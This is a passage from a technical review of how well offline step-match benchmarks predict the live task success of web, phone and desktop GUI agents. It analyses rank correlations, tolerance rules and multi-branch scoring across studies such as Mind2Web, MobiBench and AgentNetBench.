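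The ranking doesn't improve either. Flan-T5-XL still comes second, and GPT-4 and SeeAct with textual choices are now tied, even though the latter completed nearly three times as many live tasks. Three pairs are in the same order in the offline and live rankings, two are in the opposite order, and one is tied offline, so the correlation falls to about 0.17 (or 0.18 when adjusted for ties).

The rule goes wrong because it counts all mismatches equally, whether or not they affect the task's outcome. An agent that searches for trucks in the wrong city passes if its other steps match the reference. An agent that fills in the city and the date in the opposite order from the reference fails, because the swap counts as two mismatches.

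Allowing one error also helps agents more on short tasks. An agent can pass a four-step task with a step success rate of 75%, but it needs 90% on a ten-step task. It passes a one-step task whatever it does. This helps explain why the offline totals rose so much, since 37 of the 90 tasks take four actions or fewer.

Pan and colleagues later reported results with the same tolerance. A score with this tolerance is easy to compute and may help identify agents that often come close to the demonstration, but these results don't support treating it as an estimate of live success.

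### Why the order changed

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap between offline and live scores to tasks having several viable plans, only one of which is recorded in the demonstration. In one example, the annotator clicked "More" and then "Natural products database" on the next page. GPT-4V chose a more direct link on the first page that led to the same place.

The totals fit this explanation well for SeeAct. With textual choices, it had at most one mismatch with the demonstration on 11 tasks offline but completed 34 tasks live. Leaving aside any tasks the team replaced, at least 23 of its live successes were on tasks where it had missed two or more reference actions offline. The version with human grounding is better evidence because a person found the element that GPT-4V meant, so most of the remaining mismatches must concern the plan. This version missed more than a third of the reference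 actions offline but completed half the tasks live.

The existence of several viable plans for a task can explain why live scores are higher than offline ones, but not why the agents' order changed. For the order to change, the agents must differ in how many of their mismatches were harmless, as in the imaginary case of agents A and B. Fine-tuning on Mind2Web's demonstrations could produce such a difference. Flan-T5-XL had learned the annotators' habits, so its departures from the recorded route may more often have been real mistakes. Of the 22 tasks on which it had at most one mismatch offline, at least 14 must have failed live, again leaving aside replacements. The paper gives examples of valid alternatives but doesn't count them for each agent, so this explanation is an inference.

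The recording format may have hurt Flan-T5-XL in another way. Mind2Web stores Press Enter as Click, so a model trained on it learns to click where the annotator pressed Enter. This counts as correct offline, but on a live website, clicking a search box that already contains the search terms does nothing. In the live runs, MindAct had only Click, Type and Select, while SeeAct with textual choices could also press Enter and declare that it had finished. Some of SeeAct's live lead may come from these two extra actions.

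Manually closing pop-ups, by contrast, probably reduced SeeAct's lead. MindAct had no training in dealing with pop-ups and could have stalled on them, whereas SeeAct can see an advertisement and suggest closing it.

In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues describe error recovery in live runs that succeeded despite many redundant or failed actions. In their example, GPT-4V is signing up for a virtual healthcare visit when the page rejects a phone number entered in an earlier step. GPT-4V notices the error message and proposes correcting the number before it continues. A run like this succeeds despite a real error, so it isn't evidence that the task has several viable plans. The live totals don't separate successes through error recovery from successes through a different viable plan, so they don't establish the paper's claim that the gap between offline and live scores is "largely" due to variation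 in plans. Röder and colleagues later sorted a modified SeeAct's errors by hand, and their results give the claim some support, though they used a different model.

Replacing impossible tasks should raise every agent's live score, because the replacements can still be completed. It would change the agents' order only if the replacements suited SeeAct much better than Flan-T5-XL. Changes to the websites themselves are a more plausible cause of the different order, since a model fine-tuned on old versions of the pages can lose more performance when the layout changes.

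Flan-T5-XL's step success rates come from the full splits, while SeeAct's come from the 90-task subset. Flan-T5-XL leads by 44.5% to 37.9% on average over the three splits, although SeeAct leads by 42.0% to 38.9% on Cross-Domain. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of agent scored four to six points lower on a random subset than on the full splits. A similar drop for Flan-T5-XL would remove most of its average lead. The one-error totals of 22 and 11 are therefore stronger evidence of a reversal, because they have the same denominator as the live results.

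A single annotator judged each run, whereas Xue and colleagues later used at least two. The annotator could see how the agent worked and might have been more lenient with one that looked capable. The ban on logging in and making final submissions also left some room for judgement, because a task such as booking a truck had to count as complete before the booking went through. Even so, 26 verdicts would have to change to bring SeeAct with textual choices level with Flan-T5-XL, while only four would have to change to bring GPT-4 level with it.

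## Later comparisons on web, mobile and desktop agents

With only four agents, the 2024 study could not show whether offline scores usually rank agents correctly. Two papers from 2026 give both kinds of score for larger groups. The table shows how well the two rankings agree, using Kendall's rank correlation calculated from the published scores:

| Study | Agents | Offline test | Live test | Rank correlation |
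|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 13 web agents | Multimodal-Mind2Web-v2 | Online-Mind2Web, judged by o4-mini | 0.37 |
| Yang and colleagues | The same 13 | The same | Online-Mind2Web, judged by WebJudge-7B | 0.45 |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 of them, closely related | The same | Online-Mind2Web, judged by o4-mini | 0.71 |
| Yang and colleagues | The same 8 | The same | Online-Mind2Web, judged by WebJudge-7B | 0.82 |
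| Yang and colleagues | The same 8 | The same | WebArena-Lite-v2 | 0.93 |
| Gan and colleagues | 8 closely related web agents | Multimodal-Mind2Web | WebArena | 0.64 |
| Gan and colleagues | The same 8 | The same | MiniWoB++ | 0.32 |
| Yang and colleagues | 17 phone agents | AndroidControl-v2 | AndroidWorld | 0.60 |

The 2024 comparison gave a figure of 0.33. The later figures are all positive, but they range from weak to almost perfect agreement. In Yang and colleagues' web tests, the offline score matches live task success much better for closely related agents than for a mixed group.

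Unlike the 2024 study, both papers use different tasks for the offline and live tests, so a change in ranking can come from the tasks as well as from the scoring. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because the offline ones are shares of steps and the live ones are shares of tasks.

### Thirteen web agents

For the offline test, Yang and colleagues used 3,349 steps from their corrected version of the screenshot data. They counted an operation as correct only if its F1 was 1. For the live test, the agents attempted the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini and WebJudge-7B, a smaller open model, judged the runs using the WebJudge procedure.

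Three of the agents combine an OpenAI model with UGround, a separate model that finds the element the OpenAI model describes. The other ten are single models that output screen coordinates themselves. Six are from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open vision-language models, and four are the GUI-Libra agents, which Yang and colleagues trained from Qwen models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

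Eight of the agents also attempted WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of 154 tasks on locally hosted websites. Results there vary a lot between runs, so Yang and colleagues averaged four runs per agent.

| Agent | Offline step success | Online-Mind2Web, o4-mini | Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge-7B | WebArena-Lite-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5% | 19.3% | 36.7% | 26.6% |
| GUI-Libra-4B | 50.0% | 20.0% | 31.3% | 24.4% |
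| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.6% | 19.3% | 34.3% | – |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 47.0% | 26.0% | 33.3% | – |
| GUI-Libra-7B | 46.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9% | 7.3% | 19.7% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.8% | 11.0% | 27.7% | 15.3% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 42.7% | 13.7% | 29.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41.2% | 15.7% | 27.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with UGround | 40.1% | 22.7% | 36.7% | – |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 36.2% | 18.7% | 30.0% | – |
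| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5% | 9.7% | 22.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.4% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% |

The clearest reversal is between Qwen2.5-VL-32B and GPT-4.1. The Qwen model leads by almost five points offline, but with o4-mini as the judge, it completed 22 live tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 68. If the two totals are treated as independent, the 95% interval for GPT-4.1's live lead is about 10 to 21 points. With the other judge, the lead is 17 points, so the reversal holds with either judge.

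The offline score seems to underrate the OpenAI agents in general. Pairing each of the three OpenAI agents with each of the other ten agents gives 30 pairs. With o4-mini as the judge, the offline and live rankings agree on 14 pairs and disagree on 16, which is no better than chance. In all 16 disagreements, the OpenAI agent scored lower offline and higher live. With WebJudge-7B as the judge, there are 12 disagreements and two ties, and the OpenAI agent again ranked higher live in every disagreement. Random noise in the live runs would have produced some disagreements in the other direction.

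One possible reason is that the GUI-Libra agents trained partly on Mind2Web's training demonstrations, which gave them a chance to learn the annotators' habits, as Flan-T5-XL had in 2024. That wouldn't explain the result for Qwen2.5-VL-32B unless its training included similar recordings. The OpenAI models may also recover better from their own mistakes, which an offline test can't measure. These explanations are hard to separate without checking the mismatched steps by hand.

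The offline score tracks live success better within each group. It ranks the three OpenAI agents in the same order as o4-mini's verdicts. Among the ten single-model agents, its rank correlation with live success is 0.62 with o4-mini as the judge and 0.67 with WebJudge-7B. Leaving out Qwen2.5-VL-32B would raise these figures to 0.75 and 0.81, but there is no good reason to exclude it beyond its poor fit.

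The two judges' verdicts also differ. WebJudge-7B passed more runs for every agent, by 7 to 17 points, and the rank correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.74. An offline score is unlikely to correlate with either judge much more strongly than that, but the offline score's correlations across all 13 agents, 0.37 and 0.45, are still well below 0.74.

Yang and colleagues also report an offline score that gives the agent four attempts at each step and counts the step as correct if any attempt matches. The extra attempts lower the score's rank correlation with o4-mini's verdicts from 0.37 to 0.15, even though they could give credit to agents that can propose several valid actions. They add 12 points to Qwen2.5-VL-32B's step score but only about 3 points to each OpenAI agent's, so the OpenAI agents, which the metric already underrates, fall further behind.

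GPT-5 is the newest proprietary model with a step-match score in either paper, and OpenAI has long since released better models. Gan and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.5 to produce training runs and judge some answers, but they did not score it on Mind2Web. We therefore can't tell from these comparisons whether step-match scores underrate today's frontier models, although the pattern for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gives some reason to suspect that they do.

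### Related agents mostly keep their order

The eight agents with scores on all the tests are four Qwen models and the four GUI-Libra agents trained from them. On WebArena-Lite-v2, the offline and live rankings agree on the order of 27 of the 28 pairs. The exception is Qwen3-VL-8B and GUI-Libra-3B, which are about one point apart on both tests.

For the same eight agents on Online-Mind2Web, the rank correlation between offline and live scores is 0.71 with one judge and 0.82 with the other. The correlation between the two judges for these agents is 0.75, so the offline score agrees with each judge about as well as the judges agree with each other.

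Training on demonstrations raised the four Qwen models' offline step scores by 7 to 19 points. It also raised their live success in all 12 comparisons (four models on two benchmarks, one of which was scored by two judges). A higher offline score after such training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has only learned the annotators' habits.

The size of the offline gain predicted the size of the live gain less well. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's offline score by 8.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 6.7. But live success on Online-Mind2Web, as scored with o4-mini, rose by 4.3 points for the smaller model and 8.3 for the larger one.

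The high agreement on WebArena-Lite-v2 also depends on which agents are in the comparison. Yang and colleagues list live scores there for three more agents that they scored offline, taken from the earlier ScaleCUA paper:

| Agent | Offline step success | WebArena-Lite-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.0% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 36.2% | 23.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.7% | 20.8% |

Adding these agents lowers the rank correlation from 0.93 to 0.56. Some of the drop may come from differences in procedure. Yang and colleagues changed how the benchmark reads the agents' actions, and they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge of loosely worded answers after finding that GPT-4o accepted some wrong ones. Still, the GPT-4o agent again does better live than its offline score suggests, and a large Qwen2.5 model again does worse.

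### Small differences and missing abilities

Gan and colleagues compare variants of two agents, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The basic version of each agent writes its actions as text, while add-on components choose actions without generating text. In the combined version, the components choose the action when their confidence is at least 0.5, and the model writes it otherwise. They trained the components either separately or jointly with the model.

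WebArena has simulated websites that reset before each run. The team ran 174 of its tasks and scored them with the benchmark's own success checks. GPT-5.5 judged answers that could be worded in several ways. MiniWoB++ has 119 short, simple tasks, and each agent attempted every task five times. All scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Agent | Offline step success, 4B | WebArena, 4B | MiniWoB++, 4B | Offline step success, 8B | WebArena, 8B | MiniWoB++, 8B |
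|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 43.8% | 12.5% | 53.3% | 47.7% | 13.6% | 55.5% |
| Combined | 45.4% | 13.8% | 52.5% | 48.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Text only, joint training | 40.1% | 11.5% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 11.1% | 55.0% |
| Combined, joint training | 43.6% | 11.9% | 53.2% | 47.5% | 12.6% | 54.2% |
| Components only, joint training | 40.1% | 3.1% | 45.4% | 42.6% | 4.4% | 45.3% |

(The offline figures are averages over the three Mind2Web test splits. Those in the last row follow from differences that the paper reports, and the rank correlations in the opening table leave that row out.)

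The last row shows how misleading the offline score can be. At 4 billion parameters, the jointly trained text-only and components-only agents have the same step score, but the first completed 11.5% of WebArena tasks and the second 3.1%. The components-only agent can only type strings from a list, and it leaves the answer empty when a task asks a question. Mind2Web has no operation for giving an answer, so the offline test can't detect the missing answers. WebArena includes tasks that require one, such as reporting how many of a shop's reviews mention a certain phrase.

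For the separately trained agents, combining the components with text improved both the offline and the WebArena results. The average step score rose at both sizes, and the combined version completed more WebArena tasks than the text-only version in each of the three training runs. The live gains were small, at 1.3 and 1.0 points, or about two tasks out of 174.

On MiniWoB++, by contrast, the smaller agent loses 0.8 points and the larger one loses 1.9. Across the eight agents in the first four rows, the rank correlation between the two live benchmarks, MiniWoB++ and WebArena, is −0.04, compared with 0.64 between the offline Mind2Web score and WebArena. A live benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily predict results on another live benchmark better than an offline score does, especially when its tasks are much simpler and the agents are only a point or two apart.

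Which version looks better offline also depends on the benchmark. On GUIAct's recorded web tasks, the combined version scored 1.0 to 1.9 points lower than the text-only version. It also scored lower on MiniWoB++, but not on Mind2Web or WebArena.

Even when the offline and live scores agree that one agent is better, they can disagree about where it is better. Offline, the combined agents improved most on websites they had not seen in training, by 3.1 points for the smaller agent and 1.8 for the larger one. That suggests they handle unfamiliar material better. On WebArena, the whole gain came from 47 tasks that resembled ones in the training data:

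| Agent | Familiar kind of task (47) | New kind of task (127) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, 4B | 34.8% | 4.2% |
| Combined, 4B | 41.8% | 3.4% |
| Text only, 8B | 33.3% | 6.3% |
| Combined, 8B | 36.9% | 6.3% |

Before testing the agents on WebArena, Gan and colleagues trained them further on 871 steps from successful WebArena runs by GPT-5.5. The agents in all the WebArena results are therefore not exactly the ones they scored offline. The MiniWoB++ comparison doesn't have this problem, although all but 12 of its tasks had appeared in training.

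### Step scores from live runs

Researchers can also calculate a step score from live runs. In *Explorer*, Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained two agents on demonstrations that GPT-4o generated. The model explored live websites, refined a task description as it went, and then checked whether the recorded actions completed the task.

They tested the agents on Mind2Web-Live, the benchmark from Pan and colleagues that checks whether a run passes a set of key nodes. Some websites blocked automated visitors, so they used only the 83 of 104 test tasks that stayed accessible throughout. The first score below is the average share of key nodes the agent reached, and the last is the share of tasks on which it reached all of them.

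| Agent | Key nodes reached | Tasks with at most one missed | Tasks with none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 44.6% | 25.3% |
| Explorer-7B | 45.3% | 34.9% | 19.3% |
| Explorer-4B | 44.0% | 31.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.2% | 34.9% | 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.8% | 24.1% | 9.6% |
| Phi-3.5V | 28.5% | 20.5% | 2.4% |

The first and last columns rank all six agents in the same order. Some agreement is expected, because both scores come from the same runs and a task succeeds only when the agent reaches every key node. But the rankings could have differed, since an agent could reach many nodes and rarely finish a task. The result suggests that partial credit can rank agents in the same order as task success when they act on pages they reached themselves and can take any route between the key nodes.

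Allowing one missed node gives a less reliable ranking. By that measure, Qwen2-VL-7B ties with Explorer-7B and ranks above Explorer-4B, although it fully completed 12 tasks, compared with 16 for Explorer-7B and 15 for Explorer-4B. These counts are close enough that a second set of runs could change the order, but they don't support using this tolerance as a substitute for full success.

The table also shows that an agent can make partial progress while completing few tasks. Phi-3.5V reached more than a quarter of the key nodes but completed only two tasks. Its fine-tuned version, Explorer-4B, reached about 1.5 times as many key nodes and completed 15 tasks.

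### Evidence from phone and desktop agents

Phone results are evidence about the web only by analogy, because phones have smaller screens, apps differ from websites, and different annotators recorded the demonstrations. But phone tests can show whether the same problems appear outside the web.

Yang and colleagues scored 17 agents on 398 recorded phone steps from AndroidControl-v2, their corrected version of AndroidControl. The same agents attempted 115 live tasks in AndroidWorld, which uses fixed rules rather than a model to check the final state of the device. The team counted a run as a success only if the agent also declared that it had finished.

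The rank correlation of 0.60 is higher than for the 13 web agents, but agents with nearly identical offline scores can still have very different live results. GUI-Libra-3B got 57.3% of the recorded steps right and completed 29 live tasks, while GPT-4o with UGround got 57.0% right and completed 49. The offline and live rankings disagreed on 12 of the 52 pairs of an OpenAI agent and another agent. In all 12, the OpenAI agent had the lower offline score and the higher live one, the same pattern as on the web.

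Yang and colleagues also trained a version of GUI-Libra-3B that acts without writing out its reasoning. It had a step score of 48.7% on recorded phone screens, compared with 55.8% for the version that reasons, and completed 14 AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 29. The offline phone scores ranked the two agents correctly but gave little indication that one would complete twice as many tasks. On Mind2Web, which is offline data from another platform, the version without reasoning scored slightly higher (43.4% against 42.7%), so choosing by that score would have meant picking the agent that completed fewer AndroidWorld tasks.

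Having an agent summarise each step can also raise live success without changing the underlying model. On AndroidWorld, summaries raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 30.4% to 39.1% and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 27.0% to 36.5%. They probably matter less offline, where the recorded history is already clean. A step score measured on the model alone can't predict the live success of every program built around it.

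**Training checkpoints.** Yang and colleagues also measured how offline and live scores move together during training. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for matching recorded actions, and saved copies of it along the way, called checkpoints. Some training runs included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from the action probabilities it started with. The researchers then compared each checkpoint's score on AndroidControl with its success on AndroidWorld:

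| Checkpoints | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With the KL penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without it | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. Yang and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes live success more predictable from offline scores, as their theorem suggests.

The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The reported significance levels imply only about 14 checkpoints in each group. With so few, a gap between Pearson correlations of 0.89 and 0.63 would arise by chance about 11% of the time even if the checkpoints were independent, which they aren't, because successive checkpoints come from the same training run. Each group also mixes models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. If the larger model scores higher on both tests, this alone creates a correlation,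 even if the two scores are unrelated within each run.

Without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while performance fell on both the offline test, AndroidControl, and the live one, AndroidWorld. In this case, the score on held-out recorded steps was a better guide to live performance than the training reward, even though both compare the model's actions with a single demonstration.

*UItron* evaluates phone agents offline on single steps and whole tasks, and also tests them live on real Android devices in the cloud. The score for each live run is the average of scores from several vision-language models. The tests cover popular Chinese apps as well as standard English-language benchmarks.

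The UItron paper's offline and live results come from different versions of the agent. The offline scores are for UItron, which was trained on demonstrations, and the live scores are for UItron-RL, which was then trained further with reinforcement learning. The extra training is meant to improve reasoning and exploration in live environments, so a high live score could come from that training as well as from the freedom to recover from mistakes. Separating the two effects would require running both versions on both tests.

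UItron does not report both an offline step-match score and a live success score for desktop agents. It tests its agent live on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, but its offline tests of multi-step tasks use only phone recordings.

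## Offline scoring that accepts more than one action

A comparison of offline and live scores exists for desktop agents, but its offline test accepts several actions at each step instead of one. This method, called multi-branch scoring, is meant to remove the false negatives that come from relying on a single demonstration. Some benchmarks keep one recorded path and add accepted actions to each step. Another merges several demonstrations of the same task into a graph.

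### Extra actions on a single path

Im and colleagues built MobiBench from existing recordings of phone tasks. They kept each recording as the default path and annotated other valid actions at every step, for an average of about three accepted actions. The scorer works like this:

1. The agent sees a saved screen and a history, and predicts an action.
2. If the prediction matches any accepted action, the step is correct. If not, the whole task fails.
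3. After a correct step, the scorer shows the next screen on the default path, whichever accepted action the agent chose.
4. It adds the default action to the history, as if the agent had taken it.

Suppose the truck-rental form had annotations that allow either box first, and an agent starts with the date:

| Step | Saved page | Default action | Agent's prediction | Single-path | Multi-branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
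| 1 | Both boxes empty | Type the city | Type the date | Wrong | Correct |
| 2 | City filled in, date empty | Type the date | Type the date | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Both boxes filled in | Click "Find Your Truck" | Click "Find Your Truck" | Correct | Correct |

The agent now passes, which is correct if it would have entered the city next on a live website. But it typed the date twice and never typed the city, so the scorer cannot check whether it would have entered the right city.

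Im and colleagues argue that choosing a valid action at every step is effectively the same as following a correct path. This holds if the agent would do equally well on the pages its own choices would have led to, which it never sees.

The advantage of this design is that it takes less work and time. Annotators had to navigate 991 pages for 105 tasks from AndroidWorld, the live phone benchmark. Im and colleagues estimate that recording every valid route would have taken about 6,533 pages. Live checks need programmers who know how each app works internally, and AndroidWorld uses 17,458 lines of code to set up and check its 116 tasks. Live runs also took about five times as long as offline ones.

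In pilot studies, MobiBench's annotators found it hard to pick one default action when several looked plausible, so the team kept the actions from the original recordings as defaults. Because the annotators were better at correcting a list of candidate actions than at writing one from scratch, language models proposed the candidates first.

### Four scores for one phone agent

To test the method, Im and colleagues ran m3a, a simple phone agent, with GPT-4.1 on the 105 AndroidWorld tasks. They scored it in four ways and averaged the results over three runs. For the live runs, three people judged the full records, agreeing with one another 93% of the time, and AndroidWorld's own programs provided a second check. The other two scores were offline and used saved screens from the same benchmark.

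| Scoring method | Simple screens (43 tasks) | Moderate screens (46) | Complex screens (16) | All tasks | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, live | 46.5% | 24.4% | 17.4% | 32.27% | – |
| AndroidWorld's checks, live | 44.6% | 23.2% | 14.6% | 30.63% | 94.90% |
| Single-path, offline | 20.9% | 6.5% | 29.2% | 16.18% | 50.15% |
| Multi-branch, offline | 41.9% | 21.7% | 47.9% | 33.97% | 94.72% |

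(Simple screens have up to 25 elements on average and complex ones more than 40. The paper's comparison table lists 36 moderate tasks, but its dataset statistics give 46, which is the number needed to reach 105.)

Single-path scoring gave the agent half the success rate that the judges did. Accepting the extra actions removed nearly all of that gap, leaving the overall score 1.7 points too high. This method estimated the agent's average success about as well as AndroidWorld's hand-written checks did.

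### What the 94.72% measures

The paper describes the last figure in the table as "94.72% agreement with human evaluators". A reader could take this to mean that MobiBench and the judges reached the same verdict on about 95 of every 100 tasks. But the fidelity figures fit a different calculation. If H is the judges' overall success rate and S is the rate under another method, then

fidelity = 1 − |S − H| / H

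reproduces all three published values to within 0.02 percentage points. It compares two totals and ignores which tasks make them up. A program that passed 34 of the 105 tasks at random would have a fidelity of 99.7%.

Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel. Compared with the judges, multi-branch scoring passed about 2.0 fewer tasks with simple screens, 1.2 fewer with moderate screens and 4.9 more with complex ones. The net difference is less than two tasks. Adding up the three differences without letting them cancel gives 8.1 tasks, and the fidelity figures change a good deal:

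| Scoring method | Reported fidelity | Fidelity without cancelling between groups |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's checks, live | 94.9% | 95% |
| Single-path, offline | 50.2% | 38% |
| Multi-branch, offline | 94.7% | 76% |

Multi-branch scoring is still far better than single-path scoring, but it no longer matches the live checks. The breakdown also shows that 94.72% can't be the rate of task-by-task agreement. Given these differences, the two sets of verdicts must disagree on at least 8.1 of the 105 tasks, so they agree on at most 92.3%. The true agreement could be much lower, because errors can also cancel within each group.

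An agent can complete nearly the same number of tasks under two test conditions but succeed on different ones. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, one model completed 83 of 200 tasks under one condition and 82 under another, but the outcome changed on 53 tasks. The fidelity formula would put the agreement between these results at 98.8%, although the outcomes matched on only 73.5% of tasks.

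Multi-branch scoring passed 47.9% of the tasks with complex screens, while the judges passed 17.4%. Im and colleagues attribute the gap to the annotators' preference for short, direct routes. An agent that chooses a valid but longer route gets credit for its first action, and then the scorer returns it to the short route.

This is probably part of the reason, but single-path scoring also passed more of these tasks than the judges did (29.2%). An agent passes single-path scoring only if it never leaves the default path, so being put back on that path can't explain the excess. Differences between the saved screens and the live apps might explain it, and so might chance, since this group has only 16 tasks.

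### Whether the repair preserves rankings

The four-way comparison includes only one agent, so it can't show whether multi-branch scoring ranks agents correctly. This matters because Im and colleagues then use MobiBench to rank agents that differ in how they present the screen, record the history and prompt the model. They report that GPT-4.1's success rate ranges from 4.7% to 42.7% depending on these choices. For example, having the model summarise each step after seeing its result raised the rate from 32.7% to 42.7%.

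Accepting more than one action can change the gap between two models' scores. With its best configuration, GPT-4.1 leads GPT-4.1 mini by 10 points under multi-branch scoring (42.7% against 32.7%), but by 4.4 points under single-path scoring (27.4% against 23.0%). Without live results for both configurations, we can't tell which gap is closer to the difference in live task success.

GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to operate phones, completed none of MobiBench's 508 tasks offline. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) lists its live success rate on AndroidWorld as 66.4%, more than twice what m3a achieved there with GPT-4.1. The tasks and setups differ, so this isn't a paired test, but the gap is worrying because a model that does well live should be able to complete some tasks offline.

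Two actions cause most of the problem, opening the app and declaring the task finished. When Im and colleagues left these out, GUI-Owl-7B's score rose to 36.2%. They suggest that these actions are rare in such models' training data because each occurs only once per task. The model's format may also not match the benchmark's. Either way, a model that gets the app-opening action wrong fails every task that begins with it, however many alternative actions the annotators accept at later steps.

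### AgentNetBench and OSWorld

*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that an offline score that accepts more than one action can rank several agents as a live test does. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who wrote *Ponder & Press*.) The researchers recorded more than 22,000 computer tasks in a dataset called AgentNet and trained their OpenCUA agents on this kind of data. They held back 100 tasks, 61 on Windows and 39 on macOS, as an offline benchmark called AgentNetBench, which covers desktop programs and websites.

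The team grouped the recordings by topic and chose tasks near the centre of each group. People then reviewed every task, clarified its goal, removed redundant actions and added other valid actions at each step. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the project, says that each step also comes with a history. The recorded path is fixed, as in MobiBench.

It is unclear how many actions the benchmark accepts per step. The paper gives an average of 17.63 steps per task and a total of 2,143 actions. If that total includes every accepted action, there are about 1.2 per step, far fewer than in MobiBench. But the paper's breakdown by action type adds up to 1,271, so the two totals may count different things.

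The matching rules depend on the action:

- A click or drag must land inside a box around the target.
- A scroll must start inside the box and go in the right direction.
- Typed text is compared by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other.
- Keys and keyboard shortcuts must match exactly.
- The agent must end the task at exactly the right step.

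The result is a step success rate. Wang and colleagues compared it with live success on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. Five agents have published scores on both:

| Agent | AgentNetBench, steps correct | OSWorld-Verified, 15-step limit | OSWorld-Verified, 100-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
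| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

The offline and live rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. A random order would agree on at least nine pairs 4% of the time. The exception is OpenCUA-7B and OpenAI CUA, the model behind Operator. With 15 steps, their live scores are too close to separate, given that OpenCUA-7B's three runs ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. With 100 steps, OpenAI CUA leads by almost five points, which is more than OpenCUA-7B's scores varied between runs.

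Wang and colleagues describe the correlation between step score and live success as strong and say that it follows a power law, meaning that live success is proportional to the step score raised to a fixed power. They give no coefficient in the text. For the five agents above, with the 15-step limit, Pearson's correlation is 0.96 for the plain scores and 0.95 for their logarithms, which would fall on a straight line under a power law. A linear relationship therefore fits slightly better than a power law, but five points are too few to choose between them.

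A power law fitted to these five agents would also reach 100% live success at a step score of about 85% and exceed 100% at higher scores. It may describe the agents in the table, but it can't predict how a much better agent would do.

Most of the correlation comes from the gap between two groups. The general-purpose Qwen models complete 3% to 4% of the live tasks, and the three agents built for computer use complete 24% to 30%. Almost any test that separated these groups would correlate strongly with OSWorld. Readers are more likely to need help choosing among the top three agents, and the offline score ranks one of those three pairs in the wrong order.

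*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* scores six phone models in two ways, both using recorded data. The Spearman correlation with live success on AndroidWorld is 0.66 for the ordinary step-match score and 0.77 for the "semi-online" score. The two offline rankings differ only in the order of the two lowest-scoring models, so with this few models, swapping one pair accounts for the whole difference between the correlations. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level.

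Both OpenCUA agents were trained on recordings like those in the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this match in domain and action format raises the agents' scores. OpenAI CUA had no such training and still came close, so its offline score probably understates its ability relative to theirs.

The breakdown by action suggests that stopping decisions are a further reason. OpenAI CUA ended the task at the right step 80% of the time, compared with 44% for OpenCUA-7B and 56% for OpenCUA-32B. A stopping decision counts no more than a click in the step score, but stopping too early can make a whole live task fail.

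The operating system matters too. OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, which AgentNetBench doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues trained models on recordings from different operating systems. Models trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on AgentNetBench and on WindowsAgentArena, a live Windows benchmark, while those trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld. The offline score ranked the models in the same order as the live benchmark most similar to it, but a developer who relied on that score would have chosen the wrong training data for Ubuntu.

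Later papers treat the offline test as an addition to live evaluation. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) and *ReVision* (2026) both report AgentNetBench alongside OSWorld. *ReVision* uses it to measure how well an agent reasons about past screenshots without interference from the live environment. This is a narrower purpose than predicting live success, and a fixed path suits it well. (*ReVision* lists 1,091 tasks in AgentNetBench rather than 100, so anyone comparing scores should check what each paper counted.)

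### Merging demonstrations into a graph

A benchmark can also store the pages that different choices lead to. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for part of its set of phone tasks. The team interviewed 28 older adults in China and collected 249 requests in the participants' own words. They test agents live on 130 of these tasks and offline on the other 119, which involve payments, private messages and other things that are hard to repeat safely.

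For each offline task, annotators recorded several valid ways to complete it on real phones. The team then built a graph in three stages:

1. Identify screens from different recordings that show the same state, using their text, layout and app.
2. Merge those screens into a single node.
3. Connect the nodes with the actions that the annotators took.

An agent passes if its actions follow these connections to the final node and it then declares the task finished. Clicks can be off by up to 50 pixels, and typed text only has to match approximately.

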